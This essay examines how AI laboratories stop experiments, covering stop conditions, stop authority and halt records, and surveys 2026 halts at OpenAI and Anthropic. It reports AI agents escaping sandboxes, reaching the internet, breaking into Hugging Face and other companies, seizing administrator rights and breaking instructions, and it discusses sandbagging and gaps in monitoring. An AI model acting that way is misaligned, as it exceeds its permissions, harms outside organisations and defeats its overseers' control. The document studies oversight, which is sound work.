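# Stopping AI Experiments: Stop Conditions, the Authority to Halt, and the Record of a Halt

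## What stopping an AI experiment involves

An AI experiment is any work in which people run an artificial intelligence system to build it, measure it or see how it behaves. Most are ordinary computing jobs, and when one goes wrong the loss is time and electricity. A few can damage the company's own machines or harm people outside the company while they are still running. Somebody must be able to stop these experiments on grounds settled in advance, and to show afterwards what stopped and why. Railways have had rules for this since the nineteenth century and clinical trials have committees for it, but AI laboratories are still working out their own arrangements.

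### The kinds of run

A run is one continuous period of training, evaluating or experimentally using an AI model, from launch to end. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large dataset, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a leading model, this can occupy thousands of chips for months. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that a stopped run can continue from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

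Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Many of these tasks need a working computer, so laboratories supply sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers that execute the model's actions.

Inference means using a model to produce output without changing its weights. In a capability evaluation, evaluators run inference on test tasks to find out what the model can do. ExploitGym, for example, is a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. In internal trial use, staff use an unreleased model to work on the company's own code or research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks,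 so a model in internal trial use can already count as deployed.

An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it run code, open files, browse the web, and carry on through many steps with little human involvement. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes the model from the program. When a model "sends an email," it only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. The program is conventional software, so an operator can revoke its passwords or cut its network connection regardless of what the model produces.

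### Why harm can come before release

Safety rules for products usually take effect at the point of sale, and some AI rules similarly focus on models that have been deployed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Other company policies also apply before deployment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and requirements for evaluations during training.

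The stages before a model's release need attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the technical report the company published the following month.

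*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) traces the risks of testing to several causes. Evaluators do not yet know what the model can do. They may also relax safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. OpenAI, for example, ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the most the model could do. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails can plan again, try another tool, write a new one or hand part of the job to another agent, all within one run. The test rewards it for finding a way to complete the task, which may involve leaving the test environment.

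For training, the argument rests more on forecasts than on past incidents. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that, before its training is complete, a sufficiently powerful model might copy its weights off the company's hardware, speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor, or manipulate its overseers. She adds that someone could steal the weights of a model in internal use. The danger varies with the kind of run. A model in plain pretraining has no tools and takes no actions, so theft or an unexpected problem later is the more likely harm. A model can act immediately during evaluation, internal use, or reinforcement learning with tools.

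### Halts, pauses, holds and delayed releases

News reports use "pause" for almost any slowing of AI work. Four different things hide behind the word:

- A **halt** stops a run that is already under way.
- A **pause** is a halt meant to be temporary.
- A **hold** keeps a planned run from starting, or from moving to its next stage, until somebody has met a condition.
- A **delayed release** changes the date on which customers receive a model, and leaves the run untouched.

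On July 19, 2026, for example, OpenAI began stopping active ExploitGym runs, which was a halt. Earlier that month, its cyber evaluations were interrupted while engineers dealt with a compromised server. That was a pause, because the evaluations resumed on July 7. That summer the company also reported "delaying" its frontier reinforcement learning runs. This was a hold if the runs had not yet begun, but the word "delaying" doesn't make clear whether they had.

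Perez recounts that in late June OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Customers waited until July 9. During the delay, from June 26 to July 4, agents in an OpenAI evaluation held administrator rights they had seized on an internal server. Delaying the release did not affect their access.

A hold leaves nothing to clean up, but whoever halts a run has to deal with whatever it has already started. An agent may have launched programs or scheduled tasks that continue after the agent stops.

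### Six questions for a working procedure

Perez argues that stopping an AI experiment is an institutional practice. His main objection is to the phrase "kill switch", which suggests that stopping only requires a good enough button. In his view, any arrangement for stopping has to answer four questions.

Stopping an AI experiment depends on what can technically be stopped, where, how fast, and how much damage the stop itself would do. Pressing an escalator's red stop button is generally safe. A chemical plant keeps heat and pressure in check by running, so an abrupt shutdown can cause the release its operators fear, and they must shut it down in a set order. Stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity going at another.

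Stop authority is the recognised power to order or carry out a halt. A person or an automatic system can hold it. Anyone present may press an escalator's stop button, but in a process plant the authority belongs to qualified operators, regulators and courts. For AI agents, Perez finds it divided among the developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the computers, each of whom can stop only part of the system.

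Perez's description fits a product in use better than a laboratory experiment. In an experiment, one company often fills all three roles, and the divisions are within the company, between the researcher who launched the run, the security staff on call and the executives. The description applies again once an agent reaches somebody else's servers. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose agents were behind it.

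Seeing the victim is enough evidence to stop an escalator. Operators stop a plant at thresholds that engineers wrote down beforehand. The equivalent for an AI experiment is a stop condition, which is an observation, fixed before the run, that requires a halt or a hold. Perez notes two weaknesses in the AI case. The firm largely judges the evidence about its own system, and the system can corrupt that evidence, for instance by deliberately failing a test of a dangerous ability.

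A procedure for halting an experiment has to take account of what different people know. On a railway, a passenger may see the danger first, while only the controllers know what is behind the train, so the rulebook has to give weight to both. In a laboratory, the equivalents might be an engineer who notices something odd in a log, a security specialist who can interpret it, and an outside evaluator with no stake in the schedule. If only the specialist's judgement can start a halt, the laboratory will miss things that the engineer saw, but it will stop constantly if it treats every worry as decisive.

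A laboratory also needs to know what to record about a halt and when work may resume. Perez raises both matters, though outside his four headings, and found no complete answer to either in the forty governance instruments he surveyed. The halt record is the account people keep of what triggered a halt, who decided on it, what stopped and when. A restart condition states what somebody must show, and to whom, before work resumes.

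According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on October 16, 2026 asks developers to keep weights, checkpoints, logs and the actions that the controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. It also asks them to resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. That decision depends on the records, because the guidance suggests replaying the incident against the strengthened controls to check that they would have caught it.

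### Two meanings of "certified stopping"

"Certified stopping" is not an established term. Its parts turn up in two bodies of work that have little to do with each other.

In statistics and machine learning, certifying means attaching a guarantee about error to a stopping rule. *CITE* (2026) does this for a method that asks a language model the same question many times and counts the answers. The user first chooses a target answer and an error level, ε. Each vote for the target multiplies a running score by 1 + λ, and each vote for its strongest rival multiplies the score by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Sampling can stop only when the score reaches 3/ε and two further checks succeed. If ε is 5 per cent, the score must reach 60, so with λ at 0.5, a target needs twelve votes if its rival has one. The procedure then returns a stopping time and a decision on whether to certify.

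The guarantee is narrow. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) says its rule certifies which answer is the most common, but not the ranking of the others. The most common answer can still be wrong. Some automatic rules have no guarantee. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which is about cutting short a model's reasoning to save computation, mentions two rules that are learned from examples and have no guarantee, and another, Thought Calibration, that gets one by setting its threshold with a statistical test.

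None of this work is about danger, but the same form of guarantee can be used for hazardous runs. For example, a guarantee might state that if a run is within its limits, the rule will mistakenly halt it at most one time in twenty.

In the other sense, a certificate is evidence that lets an outsider check whether a halt happened as claimed. Lu proposes an independent verifier, separate from both the agent and the shutdown software, which looks for processes still running, tasks still pending and access permissions still in force. Its finding covers only the conditions it checked.

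Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers the same problem for states that have agreed to halt a whole line of research but do not trust each other. He lists 28 candidate verification mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some are not ready for use.

The discussion below covers both senses because a rule with a proven error rate is of little use if the run continues unnoticed after the rule fires, and proof that the machines were shut down does not show whether there was good reason to do so. The working definition of a certified stop is therefore a halt made by an authorised party under a rule fixed beforehand, with a record that others can check.

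### Stopping too late and stopping without cause

Under any stop rule, people can fail to stop when they should or stop when they don't need to, and Perez illustrates both failures with escalators. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the emergency stop button, and he died ten days later. But a needless stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

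An AI run keeps acting until it is stopped, and some of what it does may be permanent. Lu observes that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutdown cannot necessarily undo it. OpenAI documents a possible case of stopping too late. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an internal server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The Hugging Face break-in came two weeks later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is less clear whether a halt on June 27 would have prevented the break-in, because the evaluations did stop briefly in early July, and agents found a new way out the day after the evaluations resumed.

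The harms of stopping without cause are less dramatic and so easier to overlook. Chips stand idle, and the work done since the last checkpoint may be lost. Unrelated tasks can be stopped too if nobody has kept track of which belong to the suspect run. In an evaluation, the halt may also prevent evaluators from seeing what an agent does after its first misstep, which is often what they most need to see. A team that has had several false alarms will probably be slower to act on the next alarm.

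Lowering the threshold for a halt reduces late stops but adds needless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both. So can stronger containment, which makes waiting less risky, and Lu bases her rule on that. Under it, an agent that breaks out of an inner sandbox into a controlled test environment may continue under closer monitoring. The run must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside, if it exceeds the agreed test limits, or if the evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. The rule depends on somebody knowing whether the outer containment is sound. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents break the rules by reaching the internet, but by the company's own account it had not yet understood what that meant for containment when the evaluations resumed in July.

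## What AI laboratories halted in 2026

OpenAI has publicly described seven occasions in 2026 when it halted or held AI runs for safety reasons, and Anthropic has described three. What was stopped ranged from one model's trial use inside the company to nearly all tool-using work with a company's strongest models. Almost everything known about these episodes comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and when. They usually explained why they had stopped, but said much less about when a halt began, who ordered it and what kept running.

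### A long-running model at OpenAI

The first of these halts ended before outsiders heard of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Staff were using the model in a limited, monitored trial when it began to do things that the company's tests had missed.

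Older models tended to stop when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. On one task, a public contest to train a small language model, its instructions were to report results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. After about an hour it got out of the sandbox and posted them to a public code repository, as the contest rules specified. OpenAI withdrew the posting quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and six later record entries cite it, so pausing the model could not undo the disclosure.

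OpenAI paused internal use "due to incidents like these", which suggests that staff acted on growing concerns rather than a prewritten stop condition. The company then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before July 20, so probably in June. It did not say when the pause began or who ordered it.

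### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on the same day that it traced an attack on another company to its own agents.

The server repair that interrupted OpenAI's cyber evaluations in early July also happened to wipe the agents' message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about. OpenAI recounts that agents had rebuilt it and were back on the internet by July 8. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. From July 13 they turned back to OpenAI's own network.

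Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, about a week before July 21 according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It cut the intruders off and disclosed the attack publicly on July 16.

By OpenAI's own account, a different alarm led to its halt. On July 19 its security monitoring detected unusual use of credentials inside its own network, and staff began investigating and stopping the active ExploitGym runs. They connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, told Hugging Face, and disclosed OpenAI's part in it the next day. Nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and four since Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's machines alone after July 13, it isn't obvious when the company would have investigated.

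OpenAI soon halted more than the evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 the company shut down its training container service, which supplies the closed-off environments where jobs run. It also quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI's August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), adds that immediately after the incident the company paused inference with its leading models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

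Whether a run was paused depended on what it could do. Models that only produced text were not paused, and presumably neither was ordinary pretraining. OpenAI restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then examined each workload (a job or group of jobs on its computers) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The company did not publish the number of workloads or any dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pause lasted.

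### Astra and the summer training pauses

OpenAI's next halt concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the breach. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

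The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI introduced new controls on network access, tools, storage of the weights and monitoring, and halted any further Astra work that did not meet them. Work that met the controls could continue. OpenAI made a separate decision to delay Astra's release. A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of this plan.

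Going by OpenAI's statements, this was the first of its 2026 halts to follow from a published rule. The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it had worked out further safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra had crossed that threshold, and confirmed the designation on September 1.

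This halt has no clear end date either. On August 18 a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work given priority. That order makes sense if the safety work produces the evidence that the other runs need, but it also means that people studying the model's misbehaviour were among the first to use it again.

The August 18 statement also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which had already ended. Many readers thought the pause was just beginning. A forum thread from the time was titled *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* until a participant noticed that the pause covered only some of the training and lasted two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, places the pause in late July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise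 places it after the Hugging Face incident and adds that it included some of Astra's training.

The pause covered only OpenAI's latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face breach, so the wording did not cover runs of that kind. Similar runs may well have stopped anyway, because OpenAI had quarantined that model and shut down the container service, but readers can't tell from the announcement alone. Other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Forlini.

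OpenAI has not made clear how much the Hugging Face incident and Astra each influenced its decision to pause reinforcement learning. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and pointed to Astra as well. In a later statement on automating research, it dated the pause from the Hugging Face incident and said the pause kept its commitment to slow or stop when risks are unacceptable. These explanations differ but can be reconciled, since the first was about the safeguards and the second about the pause.

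OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In the meantime, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. In *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. The run went ahead on August 28. If the delay began when the breach was discovered, it lasted 39 days.

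It is unclear from OpenAI's statements whether it delayed the run before it began or stopped it partway through. On August 18 OpenAI called the run "planned" and "on hold", which implies that it had not begun. On September 1 it wrote that it had "restarted" a run "previously paused", which suggests that it had. The difference matters to anyone checking the record, because a run that has begun leaves checkpoints and a partly trained model, and somebody has to decide what may be done with them during the pause. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

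The company described the cost of all this only as "great". It estimated that the expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Along with the new monitoring, the company introduced a rule for pausing a run if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within thirty minutes.

### The September pause

On September 20, about a month after that rule became public, another agent escaped its restrictions. The agent, which was in an OpenAI training run, found a gap in the controls that should have kept it off the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which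 quotes at length from OpenAI's incident report, adds that the failure caused confusion over whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI will not resume training that model. By September 25, when it published the report, it had also decided on a much wider pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could limit the whole list or only the inference. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that speeds up its own development, described the pause more broadly in a post that Kahn quotes, saying that "all inference" for the most capable models remained stopped. Carroll is the only employee the coverage names in connection with the pause, but he was announcing it, and OpenAI has not disclosed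 who made the decision. OpenAI's later announcement of the restart referred to "internal inference", so the pause probably did not affect customers.

Press accounts disagree about what triggered the pause. Kahn and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) follow the incident report and tie the pause to September 20. The Insider's Russian-language article on OpenAI's restart, which draws on Reuters, instead connects the pause with mounting reports of agents out of control, including some that had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, the transcript of an NPR interview, the presenter also attributes the pause to reports of agents "acting in unexpected ways".

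The incident report is the better evidence. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough, rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The company wrote that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls, and that it had "therefore" stopped the run and later paused the rest. The government websites may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI did not give them as the reason. But the report may not cover everything that happened that weekend. Kahn notes that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

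OpenAI ended its pause on October 1, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, anyone relying on the company's last announcement would have thought its best models were still idle. OpenAI based the restart on repairs and on attacks it staged against its own defences. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a separate review but had not verified the fixes for them.

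The length of the pause depends on where one starts counting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which goes back to September 20. But on that date OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. If it decided on the wider pause as late as the day it published the report, most of the work was idle for six days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2. That is almost certainly a slip, because the 11 days fit only September 20.)

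On September 28, during the pause, news broke that OpenAI was also shelving the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The pause and the shelved release were separate decisions, though the NPR interview treats them as one announcement. If OpenAI had only shelved the release, its staff could have kept training GPT-6.1 Astra and using it internally, and agents had escaped during internal work in July and September.

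### Anthropic's two halts and one hold

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. On July 30 it announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had shown that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Here too the harm had gone unrecognised as it happened, so the halt could only prevent further cases.

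Anthropic disclosed a month later that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. It applied to the higher-risk environments used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks, and paused new product features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before the arrangement ended.

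That disclosure is in tension with Anthropic's position in August. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had paused some training for several weeks. Without dates for the pause, we cannot tell whether it was under way when Anthropic took that position. The pause also had no obvious published rule behind it. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026.

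The third episode was a hold on a training run that had not started. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

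In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. He called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison does not establish whether six weeks is substantial for safety. Anthropic had set a minimum length and a review date, but the coverage does not report what result would satisfy it in January. Such a delay gives the safety teams more time, but it is a check on the run only if a bad enough finding would prolong it.

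Heath had suggested in August that a publicly traded company making OpenAI's move would probably face a strong market reaction. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it announced the delay, and they rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, and the announcement was part of a longer essay on regulation. Still, the rise is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will punish any laboratory that holds back a run.

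### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No comparable halt or hold is publicly documented at Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, though KTVU's list includes incidents involving Google and Meta models. In a test in May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies, which Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. A Meta model hacked another company during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, because a configuration error had given the model internet access. KTVU does not mention anyone stopping a run in either case.

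That is weak evidence about what happened inside the two companies. Either may have stopped the tests without disclosing it, just as Anthropic did not disclose its training pause for weeks. Because no law or shared practice ensures that every halt is made public, outsiders cannot distinguish a laboratory that often stops tests without saying so from one that never stops them.

### The halts side by side

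"None named" in the table means that the company's published account identifies no decision-maker; "none reported" means that press coverage does not.

| Activity | Trigger | Decision-maker | Exemptions | Duration | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Repeated unwanted actions in trial use | None named | None stated | Start undated; over several weeks before July 20 | Examples and a summary of tests, with few figures |
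| OpenAI: ExploitGym runs, then inference with code or internet tools | Security alert on July 19; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | None named | Runs without code execution or internet tools | Began July 19–20; ended piecemeal, undated | Company technical report; separate report by METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new controls | Finding on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level | None named | Work that met the controls | From August 7; many workloads still paused on August 18 | Capability results and description of safeguards |
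| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Hugging Face breach; Astra also cited | None named | Other research and customer products | Two weeks, from late July | Description of new safeguards |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same concerns, and signs of misalignment | None named; Altman gave a reason | Smaller-scale training and tests | Start undated; ended August 28 | Statement that new requirements were in place |
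| OpenAI: training run in which an agent got online | Escape on September 20 | None reported | None | Permanent | Incident report |
| OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | Same escape | None reported; Carroll announced it | Less capable models | Ended October 1; 11 days by OpenAI's count | Incident report; summary of security tests in October |
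| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised actions in earlier evaluations | None reported | Not reported | From July 23; end not reported | Findings from review of 141,000 runs |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Same incidents | None reported | Other training | Several weeks, undated | Company post and statement to Axios |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | No specific incident | None reported; Amodei announced it | Not reported | At least six weeks, November to January | Amodei's essay |

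## Writing stop conditions before a run starts

Except in the case of Astra, OpenAI staff mostly seem to have decided on their 2026 halts while they were still working out what had happened. Writing a stop condition beforehand lets staff make the hardest part of that decision when no deadline is close and nobody knows whose project will suffer. It also gives outsiders something to check the decision against.

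### The parts of a condition

"Stop if the model behaves dangerously" is too vague to apply during a run. A usable stop condition specifies something that people or machines can observe, the threshold at which it counts, and the time allowed for measuring it or responding to it. It also specifies who decides, what happens by default if nobody decides in time, and what to do if the measurement is missing or unreliable.

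The thirty-minute rule that OpenAI published in August 2026 has most of these parts. The observation is a single highest-priority alert, which the monitoring system issues when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within thirty minutes that the alert is false. When on-call staff looked into an alert about the ExploitGym evaluation on June 27 and let it continue, no published rule required them to rule out the worse explanation first.

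The rule still has gaps. Three teams share the decision, and OpenAI has not published what happens if they disagree. The company aims to issue the alert within thirty minutes after its monitoring flags the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The monitoring requirement covers training and evaluation with tools only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

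The rule for missing measurements is the easiest part to forget, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved model can look the same on a screen. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra on August 7. But the passage in the framework does not commit the company to doing this every time.

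A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells evaluators to work around this or to use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to work out the upper bound.

### Five kinds of trigger

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. The *Preparedness Framework* has one for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. This condition specifies a quantity, a threshold and a time window, but it would be met only after months of very fast progress. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. The framework's alternative condition, a "superhuman research-scientist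 agent", could give earlier warning but is much harder to measure.

The thirty-minute rule covers unauthorised actions, and any such condition depends on a clear list of what the model may do. OpenAI's long-running model followed a contest's rules but broke its own instructions when it posted its results publicly. Whoever writes a run's permissions needs to resolve such conflicts before the agent meets them.

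Loss of containment can be simpler to define. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a policy of training frontier models with no live internet access, so a single connection counts as a failure, and a machine can apply that threshold. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the agents were allowed to visit a thousand approved websites, somebody would have to judge whether each odd request was a breach.

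Loss of monitoring needs its own stop condition. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the service OpenAI uses to authorise or stop research jobs. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests for model output fail, so the default is to stop. This default may not cover the loss of a monitor, because Control Room stops a job when a monitor requests it, and a monitor that had failed would send no request. A laboratory could therefore have the monitor send a regular signal and pause the run if the signal stops.

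A limit on time or computing power is the easiest stop condition to measure but the least informative about danger. It is useful because it requires somebody to decide again whether to expand or continue a run. For example, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that adjusts computing power for better training methods.

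No list of stop conditions will be complete. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that its existing evaluations had not captured, so those failures would not have triggered a condition tied to the evaluations. The list should include a condition for behaviour that nobody foresaw, with a named person to judge it.

### Halting clauses in company frameworks

The conditions above apply to particular runs. Companies also publish general policies on when they would stop developing a model. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted.

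OpenAI's clause is the most direct of the three leading companies'. At the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, "specified" would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down adequate safeguards before building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the two passages together require more than the clause alone. But neither passage makes the end of the halt depend on a test that outsiders could repeat.

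An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high and that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for some safeguards. Such a high threshold would make halts rare, and without a clear standard of assurance it would be hard to judge when a halt should end.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

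OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. No replacement for the April 2025 version is publicly known as of December 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In version 3.0, as quoted by METR, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on how much a model adds to expected harm "at severe scale". Evaluators can't determine that from a test score alone, because they must first estimate who would use the model and how successful they would be. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the warning thresholds before protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. A hold was therefore only one option,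 whereas OpenAI's clause requires a halt.

Meta says more bluntly that if a model has reached the critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". But Meta still has to decide when a risk cannot be mitigated, and a team that wants to continue can usually propose another mitigation to try.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic used to have the plainest commitment of all. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

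Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and ended that arrangement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The latest publicly known version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), was out by July 8.

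Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to what it had learned over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and promised more transparency and accountability. The condition about competitors suggests another reason, which is that a careful company that stops while less careful ones continue may lose influence without making anyone safer. Amodei made a related argument in November that a company can do more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices if it is in the lead.

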